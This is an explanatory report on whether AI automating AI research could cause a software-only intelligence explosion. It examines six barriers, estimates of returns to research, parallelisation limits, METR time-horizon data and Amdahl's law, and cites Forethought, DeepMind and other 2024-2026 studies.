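# Six candidate barriers to a software-driven intelligence explosion: data, compute, paradigm, research difficulty, conceptual novelty and deliberate slowdown

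## What a software intelligence explosion is and what could stop it

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems make the next improvements faster, and progress accelerates without any more computer chips. Software means everything in an AI system except the hardware: the learning algorithms, the training data, the code, and the arrangements that let a finished model use tools or work in a team. Nobody has observed such an explosion. Whether one is possible depends largely on six barriers: shortages of data, shortages of computing power, limits in the way engineers build today's models, the growing difficulty of research, a possible inability of AI systems to form new concepts, and a decision by governments or companies to slow down.

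### From Good's machine to software alone

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. In 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a machine able to design better machines might not cause an explosion, either because ideas become harder to find or because some scarce input limits further improvement.

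The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for the process Good described, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also argued that it could end in an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts that critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet held that diminishing returns or more basic constraints would prevent AI from rapidly advancing beyond human comprehension.

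Sceptics of an intelligence explosion have often pointed to hardware, because better chips need factories that take years to build. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) avoids this objection by assuming that the stock of chips stays constant from the moment AI can do all of AI research, and examines whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. Software improvements also feed back into research faster than hardware improvements do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) observe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while hardware improvements usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

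Definitions of an "intelligence explosion" differ in how much acceleration they require. Chan and colleagues use the term for an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the mathematical case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the more modest case in which AI systems are enough to accelerate progress even if outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute, do not grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines a software-driven explosion as self-sustaining acceleration with fixed compute and fixed human labour.

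### How engineers build a model, and what the chips do

Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of mostly human-written text, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. The parameters then stay fixed, but the finished model's answers can still improve in use if it spends longer on a problem, by writing out intermediate steps, sampling several attempts and searching among them, retrieving documents or using tools.

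The balance between these stages has shifted quickly. In March 2025, Forethought wrote that training after pretraining was still far shorter than pretraining itself. By the following year, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the later stages had begun to match and overtake pretraining in computing power used.

Computing power, or compute, has three uses in an AI company:

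- Training compute goes into the run that produces a finished model. Such runs can take three months or more.
- Experiment compute goes into trying out research ideas, often on smaller models.
- Inference compute runs finished models, whether for customers or, in an automated laboratory, as researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between compute for experiments, inference and training because a shortage of each has a different effect. Experiments and inference help to discover better algorithms, and training compute turns those algorithms into a more capable model. A company with a fixed stock of chips can still move them from one use to another. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second, and expected the number of copies to reach many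 millions within a few years. But the number of copies can overstate how much research they could do. If the first AI able to do the work needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would be equivalent to a few thousand experts. Chips that are running AI researchers also can't be used at the same time to test the researchers' ideas.

Software progress eases all of this by delivering the same capability for less compute. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms produced a 700-fold drop between 2019 and 2026 in the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at predicting text. Efficiency therefore doubled roughly every nine months. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by such efficiency gains, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a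 year from all sources. In a software intelligence explosion, physical compute stays fixed, so all the acceleration has to come from efficiency gains.

Greater efficiency alone may not be enough for an explosion. Tadepalli distinguishes efficiency from capability, the range of research tasks that AI can do at all. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of the work, while greater efficiency increases its output on the share it already does. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress on one cannot make up for too little on the other.

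### Speed-up and parity

AI already speeds up its own development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that AI capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the gain (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026, as reported by Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges that the estimate puts Anthropic past its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed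 much.

A software intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner. An AI assistant that doubled researchers' output once and then stopped improving would speed up progress, but the pace would then stay constant.

A more telling milestone is AI-human parity, the point at which a company's AIs alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Doubled progress doesn't necessarily mean a company has reached parity, because its engineers may get through twice as much work with an assistant that would choose the wrong problems and achieve little on its own. Cunningham and colleagues define a similar milestone, "R&D automatability", as the point at which AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. They add that a company might reach this point and still employ people. Forethought's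 starting point is more demanding, since it requires AI that can replace any remote worker in AI research and development. AIs could reach parity even if they were worse than the best people at some tasks, provided they made up for it in numbers or speed.

Parity matters because beyond it most of the research effort can grow as the software improves. Whether progress then accelerates still depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find and on what else the research needs.

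### The barriers in *From AGI to ASI*

In June 2026 fourteen researchers published *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after it reaches human level. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with roughly the ability of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every field. In their example, an ASI would reliably do better on a problem than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on it for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

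They describe four routes from one to the other: more compute, models and data; a new paradigm in algorithms; large collectives of AI systems; and recursive improvement. Their original table listed six bottlenecks along these routes, with factors that might counter each. A later revision added a seventh, the evaluation problem.

| Barrier | How it could slow or stop progress | Possible counters |
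|---|---|---|
| Data wall | High-quality data runs short or grows too slowly | Synthetic data, simulations, practice and self-play; methods that need less data |
| Resource demand | Investment, chips, energy and sites cannot keep pace with scaling | Income from AI; greater efficiency; large-scale construction |
| Insufficient neural paradigm | Large pretrained networks cannot reach AGI, even with further training, reasoning and tools | More research, with help from AI systems below AGI |
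| Research gets harder | Further advances take more effort, money or compute once the easy ideas are gone | AI researchers that choose better experiments and cost less to run |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems that learn mainly from human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data | Very large groups of AI systems; learning through interaction |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or a public backlash lead to regulation or caps | Economic and political pressure; international rivalry |
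| Evaluation problem (added later) | Tests and feedback fail for general abilities beyond human level | AI that helps to build tests and speeds up human feedback |

Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question how much each barrier on their list matters. Their list covers all four routes to superintelligence, so several of the barriers change when only software is allowed to improve.

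Resource demand changes most. In their account, the difficulty is paying for more chips and power, and they expect this to matter little if progress comes mainly from better algorithms. By definition, a software explosion needs no new chips, but the existing chips may not support enough experiments and training runs. That is a separate problem and could turn out to be the harder one.

Some counterarguments also weaken or disappear. Building more computing capacity is no longer an option. Generating synthetic data and running simulations use compute, which must now be taken from training, experiments or inference. The reply to "research gets harder" also relies partly on hardware. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They answer that tenfold yearly growth in effective compute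 would multiply the number of artificial researchers by 18 in a little over a year, but concede that new hardware accounts for part of that growth. If efficiency improved at the pace of the 700-fold gain above, and the compute needed to run models fell as fast as the compute needed to train them, software alone would take about three years, unless AI had already sped up progress.

Deliberate slowdown becomes harder to enforce. As Forethought notes, most proposals for governing AI rely on regulating hardware, and a company that advances through software alone buys no additional hardware that a regulator could track.

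Chan and colleagues consider only the software route, and their list of barriers is somewhat different. It includes diminishing returns, compute and data, but also tasks that resist automation and processes that take time, such as long training runs. These last two don't have their own rows in the DeepMind table, though they matter a great deal when everything else in the loop is speeding up.

### Delay, cost, ceiling and halt

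Genewein and colleagues distinguish frictions, which slow progress, from fundamental limits, which would hold it on a plateau for years. This division is too coarse for studying an explosion, because a friction can end acceleration or leave it intact. We need to distinguish barriers that delay progress once, delay every step by the same amount, cap its speed, or stop it.

Suppose that each step of progress doubles the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and that every step requires the same amount of research. If the first step takes 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3, then 1.5, and the whole infinite series takes 24 months. Physical limits would interrupt the series before then, but the arithmetic makes it easy to compare the effects of the barriers.

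| Barrier | Length of successive steps, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … | The series ends at 24 months |
| A single delay of six months | 18, 6, 3, 1.5, … | It ends at 30 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25, … | It ends at 36 months |
| No step can take less than three months | 12, 6, 3, 3, 3, … | Acceleration ends; progress continues at a steady rate |
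| A halt after the third step | 12, 6, 3 | Progress ends at 21 months |

Making every step take 50% longer adds a full year in total, but each step still takes half as long as the one before. An argument that a barrier slows AI research, even greatly, therefore does not show that it prevents an explosion.

A fixed delay affects progress differently from a proportional one. If every new model needs a month of safety testing, regardless of how good the software is, steps that would have taken 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months take 13, 7, 4 and 2.5 months, and later steps approach one month each. Testing adds little to the first step but eventually takes up most of the time. Training time could have the same effect if runs had a minimum length. Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. For example,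 a thirtyfold gain could allow a run three times shorter and a system ten times larger. This argument holds only as long as runs can keep getting shorter.

Each doubling of efficiency may also take more research than the last. Forethought illustrates this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers, and each later doubling doubles the number again. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, and keep getting shorter, so that their total never exceeds 8 months. Progress neither speeds up nor slows down when the work per doubling grows exactly as fast as the workforce, which economists express as returns to research, r, equal to one.

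Progress can stay fast even if it stops accelerating. With the table's minimum doubling time of three months, software efficiency would still grow sixteenfold a year, against about two and a half times a year in the GPT-2 comparison. Even a fizzle, where progress slows over time, can start fast. In a case Forethought works through, the first doubling takes one month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

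Early observations may not show which effect is operating. The histories with a three-month minimum and with no barrier are identical for the first 21 months. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that accelerating and decelerating forces can operate together, that the difference between their growth rates is hard to measure at the onset, and that both rates may change later. A company whose research has sped up twice in a row has good evidence that no ceiling lies below its current speed, but very little evidence about how far above that speed a ceiling might be.

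## Research difficulty

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more effort. In AI, they have already learned to remove duplicated text from web data and to balance the size of a model against the amount of data it trains on. Nobody can make those gains twice, as Tadepalli points out, and AI systems that take over the research will have to start from the problems that remain.

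The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared the number of researchers in a field with the progress those researchers made, and found that progress per researcher typically falls as a field matures. For Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, they found that the number of researchers had risen 18-fold since the 1970s.

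The 18-fold rise in chip researchers is a little over four doublings. According to Genewein and colleagues, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, or roughly 23 doublings in forty years. So although chip research became much harder, each doubling of the workforce came with five or six doublings of computing power per dollar. Whether AI progress would accelerate therefore depends on how fast research gets harder compared with how fast the AI workforce grows.

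### The condition for acceleration

A simple model relates the efficiency of AI software, S, to all the research effort so far, E. If S doubles r times whenever E doubles, then S is proportional to E^r. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to S.

To double S, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the doubling before it, but twice as many researchers are now available to do the work. The time per doubling changes by a factor of

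2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

At r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. At r = 0.5, each takes twice as long. Small differences in r add up quickly over several doublings:

| r | Work per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling, if the first takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 96 months |
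| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | 20 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | 3.8 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 1.2 times | 0.59 times | 3 weeks |

The earlier example of steps lasting 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months assumed that research never gets harder, which corresponds to an infinite r. If r = 2 and the first step still takes 12 months, the series ends after about 41 months instead of 24.

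The formula probably exaggerates how sharply progress would speed up or slow down. Doubling the number of researchers working in parallel rarely doubles the pace, because some duplicate each other's work and all share the same chips for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) therefore multiplies the exponent by p, the number of doublings in pace that would result from doubling the number of parallel researchers overnight. The threshold stays at r = 1, but with the paper's median p of 0.3, an r of 2 means each software doubling takes only 10% less time than the one before, compared with 29% less in the simple version. Even at r = 2.5, software has to double about five times for the pace of progress to double once.

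Forethought's analysis also assumes that r stays constant over many doublings. In March 2025, Forethought defended this assumption partly by analogy with manufacturing, where costs often fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Transistors and solar panels have followed this pattern for decades. Forethought acknowledged that this evidence is indirect and that a different relationship between effort and progress could overturn its analysis.

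### Estimating r from past research

Economists can already estimate r from human research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares several methods. The quickest is to divide the growth rate of output by that of research effort. From 1948 to 2014, productivity in the United States grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a different method and got about 0.32. If AI software behaved like the American economy, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last, and an explosion would be impossible.

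Erdil and colleagues doubt that the American data can support such a precise figure. Productivity and the number of researchers rose together so steadily that it's hard to tell whether one caused the other. When Erdil and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for random fluctuations, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

Part of the difficulty is deciding whose work to count. For chess programs, it could be the few people who write the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and in a young field these two groups can grow at very different rates. Bloom and colleagues had the same problem with the falling price of light, which they left out because they could not add up all the relevant research, from electric generators to LEDs. Estimates of r for AI have the same weakness, and are further complicated because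 researchers' computing power grew along with their numbers.

But estimates for software and hardware are much higher than those for the whole economy. Forethought collected many of them, and Tadepalli lists a later one by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for language models.

| Field | Estimate of r | Range, where given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | | Erdil and colleagues |
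| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Forethought |
| Data needs in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | | Forethought |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | | Forethought |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | | Forethought |
| AI chips | about 5 | | Forethought |

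Some of these figures are very rough. For algorithms in general, Forethought divided a typical 28% yearly gain in efficiency by the 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The estimate for language models is the most relevant to a software explosion, and its whole range is above one, but it describes a period when both compute and staff were growing fast.

Forethought's best guess in March 2025 was that r for AI software lay between about 1 and 4, after allowing for improvements that the efficiency figures miss, such as better use of tools and new capabilities. It lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips. One reason is that researchers have so far had more and more computing power for experiments. Another is that each new scale of hardware gave them new easy ideas to try, which would run out if the hardware stopped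 growing.

### The rate of software progress

Every estimate of r for AI depends on how fast software has improved, and nobody knows that rate well. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group, compares estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. The central estimates run from threefold to about twentyfold a year, and the error bars extend from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

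Some of these estimates come from fitting a line through models that reached a chosen level of capability with less and less compute. There are often very few such models. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two models would imply that the training compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

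Other researchers fit statistical models of compute, capability and time, and their results can depend heavily on the models' assumptions. One model assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given moment. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated rate to as little as a ninth. There is also little published data on the compute that companies spend on training after pretraining, so the estimates don't fully capture progress in that stage.

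The essay's author, who does not speak for Epoch AI as a whole, guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold, efficiency would have risen a million-fold in the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though the two models have fairly similar designs. The author suspects that better training data accounts for much of the gain.

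One way to obtain better data is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability, but a company with the most advanced model has no better model to distill. A measured rate of progress that includes these gains therefore overstates how quickly the most advanced models can improve.

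The rate is uncertain enough to allow either an explosion or a fizzle. According to the figures Tadepalli uses, staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 1.2 doublings a year. If software efficiency triples each year, it doubles 1.6 times, so r is about 1.3. The guess of tenfold gives an r of about 2.7, and the 80% interval around that guess gives a range of 0.8 to 4.5. Despite the high central figure, the essay's author came to consider an explosion less likely after reviewing the evidence, because some of the measured gains appear only when training runs get larger.

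### The reply from *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues think research difficulty may be only a minor friction, because tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would multiply the number of AI researchers by 18 in about 15 months. They add that a company could run about 20 times as many within hours by moving chips from other work.

But the tenfold growth combines better chips (1.5-fold a year), more spending on chips (2.5-fold) and better algorithms (threefold). A software explosion relies only on better algorithms. At threefold a year, the number of AI researchers a company can run takes about 2.6 years to grow 18-fold. The company can get there faster by moving chips from other work to research, but only until research has all the chips.

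Even 2.6 years would be quick compared with the decades the chip industry needed. But a growing workforce produced the threefold annual improvement in software. The human workforce would grow almost tenfold in 2.6 years if it grew 2.4-fold a year. If the number of human researchers stopped growing, AI researchers would have to make up for the lost growth just to keep software improving threefold a year.

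The 18-fold growth in the chip research workforce also means little without the accompanying progress, which was more than twenty doublings of performance. Suppose AI researchers raised total research effort 18-fold. At r = 0.5, software efficiency would rise only about fourfold, so the same chips could run four times as many AI researchers, and the next 18-fold increase in effort would take much longer. At r = 1.3, efficiency would rise about 40-fold, and the next increase would come sooner. The reply succeeds only if r is above one, and the estimates of r do not justify calling research difficulty minor when the stock of chips is fixed.

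### The size and speed of an explosion

In August 2025, Forethought turned the model into a forecast. It begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, and it holds compute constant from then on. To choose a value for r, Forethought started from computer vision and made a series of adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
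|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Developers can use efficiency gains to train more capable models | 2.8 |
| Tools, prompting and later training stages also improve | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger scale of hardware brings fresh ideas | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Most of these adjustments are guesses, and the result depends on them. When a company uses a twofold gain in training efficiency to build a better model, Forethought counts the improvement as two doublings of the AI workforce. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity about 2.5. If the improvement were worth only one doubling, r would be about 0.9 even before the final adjustment. Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the starting value of r, with about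 a 60% chance that it is above one.

Software cannot improve forever, so r must eventually fall to zero. Forethought estimated how far away that point is by comparing AI with people. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Forethought widened this estimate to a range of 100 to 1,000,000 times.

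People are probably not at the limit either. They see little data for the number of connections in their brains, and spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work. Nerve signals are slow, and unlike AI models, the brain can't reuse the same connection strengths in different places. Forethought guessed that removing such constraints could improve efficiency by another factor of 10^4 to 10^10. In total, software could then become 10^6 to 10^16 times more efficient. These figures are highly speculative. The largest historical gain Forethought cites is about a hundredfold over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

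In the simulations, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. At the median values, r drops below one about a sixth of the way to the limit, after roughly a 70-fold gain in training efficiency. From then on, each doubling takes longer than the last.

In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress happened in one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. Three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. But these percentages tell us little about acceleration, because they would have been almost the same if the pace had never changed after the initial jump. Forethought assumed that full automation would immediately speed up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, and that software had recently accounted for half of all AI progress. Three years of total progress in one year therefore requires software to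 advance at six times its recent pace, and ten years requires twenty times. In the assumed distribution, 60% of initial speed-ups are at least 6, and 17% are at least 20.

The forecast may also be too high because AI is already speeding up research, so less capable systems may have used up many of the easier improvements by the time AI can do all the work. Forethought tested this by simulating a gradual build-up with higher starting returns and more room for improvement. The share of runs with at least ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, although Forethought attributes the rise to the more generous starting values.

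### How long acceleration could last

The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that an intelligence explosion requires a strong assumption about growth. Genewein and colleagues cite his 2024 paper when they discuss hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, so that the quantity would reach infinity in finite time if nothing interfered. They agree that continued hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and note that growth in finite systems usually slows long before that point and follows an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research.

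This is a good objection to the idea that acceleration could continue indefinitely, but a weaker one to a shorter explosion. If r stayed above one for ten doublings and then fell below one, software would become about a thousand times more efficient, at an increasing pace, before progress started to slow. To rule that out, a critic would have to show that r is already below one or soon will be.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models an intelligence explosion that starts and later ends. The model's "reproduction number" compares how much a gain in AI capability helps later research with how much harder the next gain has become. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next while this number is above one and die away when it is below one. As the good ideas within one approach to AI run out, the number eventually falls below one, but a major new approach could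 raise it again.

In the basic version of Burtsev's model, hiring more people or buying more compute speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of an explosion, and an explosion could at first look like ordinary improvement. The speed of an explosion also depends on how long each new system takes to develop. If the reproduction number is two, the effects of a gain can at most double in each development cycle, no matter how much research is done. Burtsev finds that companies that learn from each other can produce an explosion together even when none of them could alone.

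### Efficiency returns and capability returns

All the estimates of r so far treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to some number of weaker ones. Tadepalli considers this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than a leading researcher in the field. Tadepalli's model therefore replaces r with separate returns for efficiency and capability.

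For tasks AI can already do, efficiency returns measure how many times its output per unit of compute doubles when total research effort doubles. Capability returns measure growth in the maximum amount of research a company could do with unlimited AI labour. As long as some tasks need people, those people limit this maximum, which rises when AI learns to do more of the tasks.

An explosion requires both efficiency returns and capability returns to be above one. If only efficiency returns are high enough, the company ends up waiting for its human researchers. If only capability returns are high enough, the AI researchers have to cover more and more tasks without growing much in number.

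Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli combines four measurements into an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year and compares it with the 2.4-fold yearly growth in staff. Three of the measurements lie between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold. The fourth, which counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of training, is 1.1-fold. Leaving it out would raise the estimated returns to about 1.26, and using it alone would lower them to about 0.1.

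Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, using METR's data on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software. To convert time horizons into a share of research, Tadepalli looked at how long people took on 96 of METR's tasks and inferred that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

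That inference is less secure than the high estimate makes it seem. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Research projects can last for months, and METR's tasks have clearer goals and are easier to score than most real work.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 49% of them, both kinds of returns were above one, which means an explosion. Only capability returns were high enough in 37%, and only efficiency returns in 7%. Tadepalli does not offer 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and describe past AI development. The finding that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations is sturdier. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress also affected the results more than all the other uncertainties combined. An explosion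 occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The model may overstate the chance of an explosion because it leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could prevent one. It may also understate the chance, because it assumes that people always keep some share of the research and counts an AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as a more efficient worker. It therefore cannot represent the fully automated company that Forethought's forecast starts from.

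### Limits to parallel research

Research difficulty also depends on how many researchers can usefully work at once. A factory that doubles all its workers and machines can make at least twice as many goods, but two research teams might make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that economic models have taken too little account of this.

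Many models include some waste from duplicated work, as Forethought's does with p. But they assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are already millions of them. With enough researchers, progress in these models can be arbitrarily fast. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

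AI research has similar constraints. Many calculations in a training run or experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once without making any single experiment much shorter. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

Better tools and organisation can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. Trammell calls these "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast this technology improves:

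- If it keeps pace with the growing AI workforce, the usual condition for an explosion still applies.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

In Trammell's model, an r below one would therefore still rule out an explosion, but an r above one would no longer be enough to produce one. This weakens the case for an explosion based on historical estimates of r, because human research teams never grew fast enough to show where the limit is.

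AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to allow a large, one-time increase in the number of useful researchers. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, although developers may eventually be able to make them more varied than a human team. Even if adding more copies no longer helped, research could still speed up as each researcher became more capable.

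Researchers have barely begun to measure these limits. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. At some group size, additional agents would mostly repeat others' work. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how quickly that group size can grow.

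## How much of AI research AI can do

Rising difficulty would matter less if AI could supply all the extra researchers. So far AI can do only part of the work, which limits how much it can speed up the whole. Suppose AI takes over 80% of a 100-day research project and works 20 times as fast as people. The automated part shrinks from 80 days to 4, but the human part still takes 20, so the project takes 24 days instead of 100, a speed-up of only about 4.2 times. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

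| Share of the work AI does | Overall speed-up if AI is 20 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.2 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 10 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 17 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 20 times | no limit |

Once human work takes up most of a project's time, making AI faster helps little, and further gains have to come from giving AI more of the work. People can start other projects while they wait for the AI, but each project still needs 20 days of their time, so the same team can finish at most five times as many projects as it could without AI. Checking the AI's work reduces the gain further. If reviewing the AI's share takes people a tenth as long as doing it themselves, the project takes 32 days and the speed-up falls to about three.

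### Time horizons

The most widely cited evidence on what AI can do unaided is METR's data on time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, for public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that, on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

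The exact length of a horizon is much less certain than the trend. In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. Few of the tasks were very long, and METR had guessed how much time a person would need for many of the long ones. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. The later figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, but the two are only loosely comparable because METR used harder tasks to obtain it.

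METR normally treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as that task's exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for failed attempts, small samples and tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons themselves changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

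At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of growth, so even a large error in the level would barely change a forecast. An error in the trend would matter more. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's most skilled testers worked on the hardest tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong.

### Research without an answer key

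Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, but much of AI research doesn't. METR therefore added some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues found, however, that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

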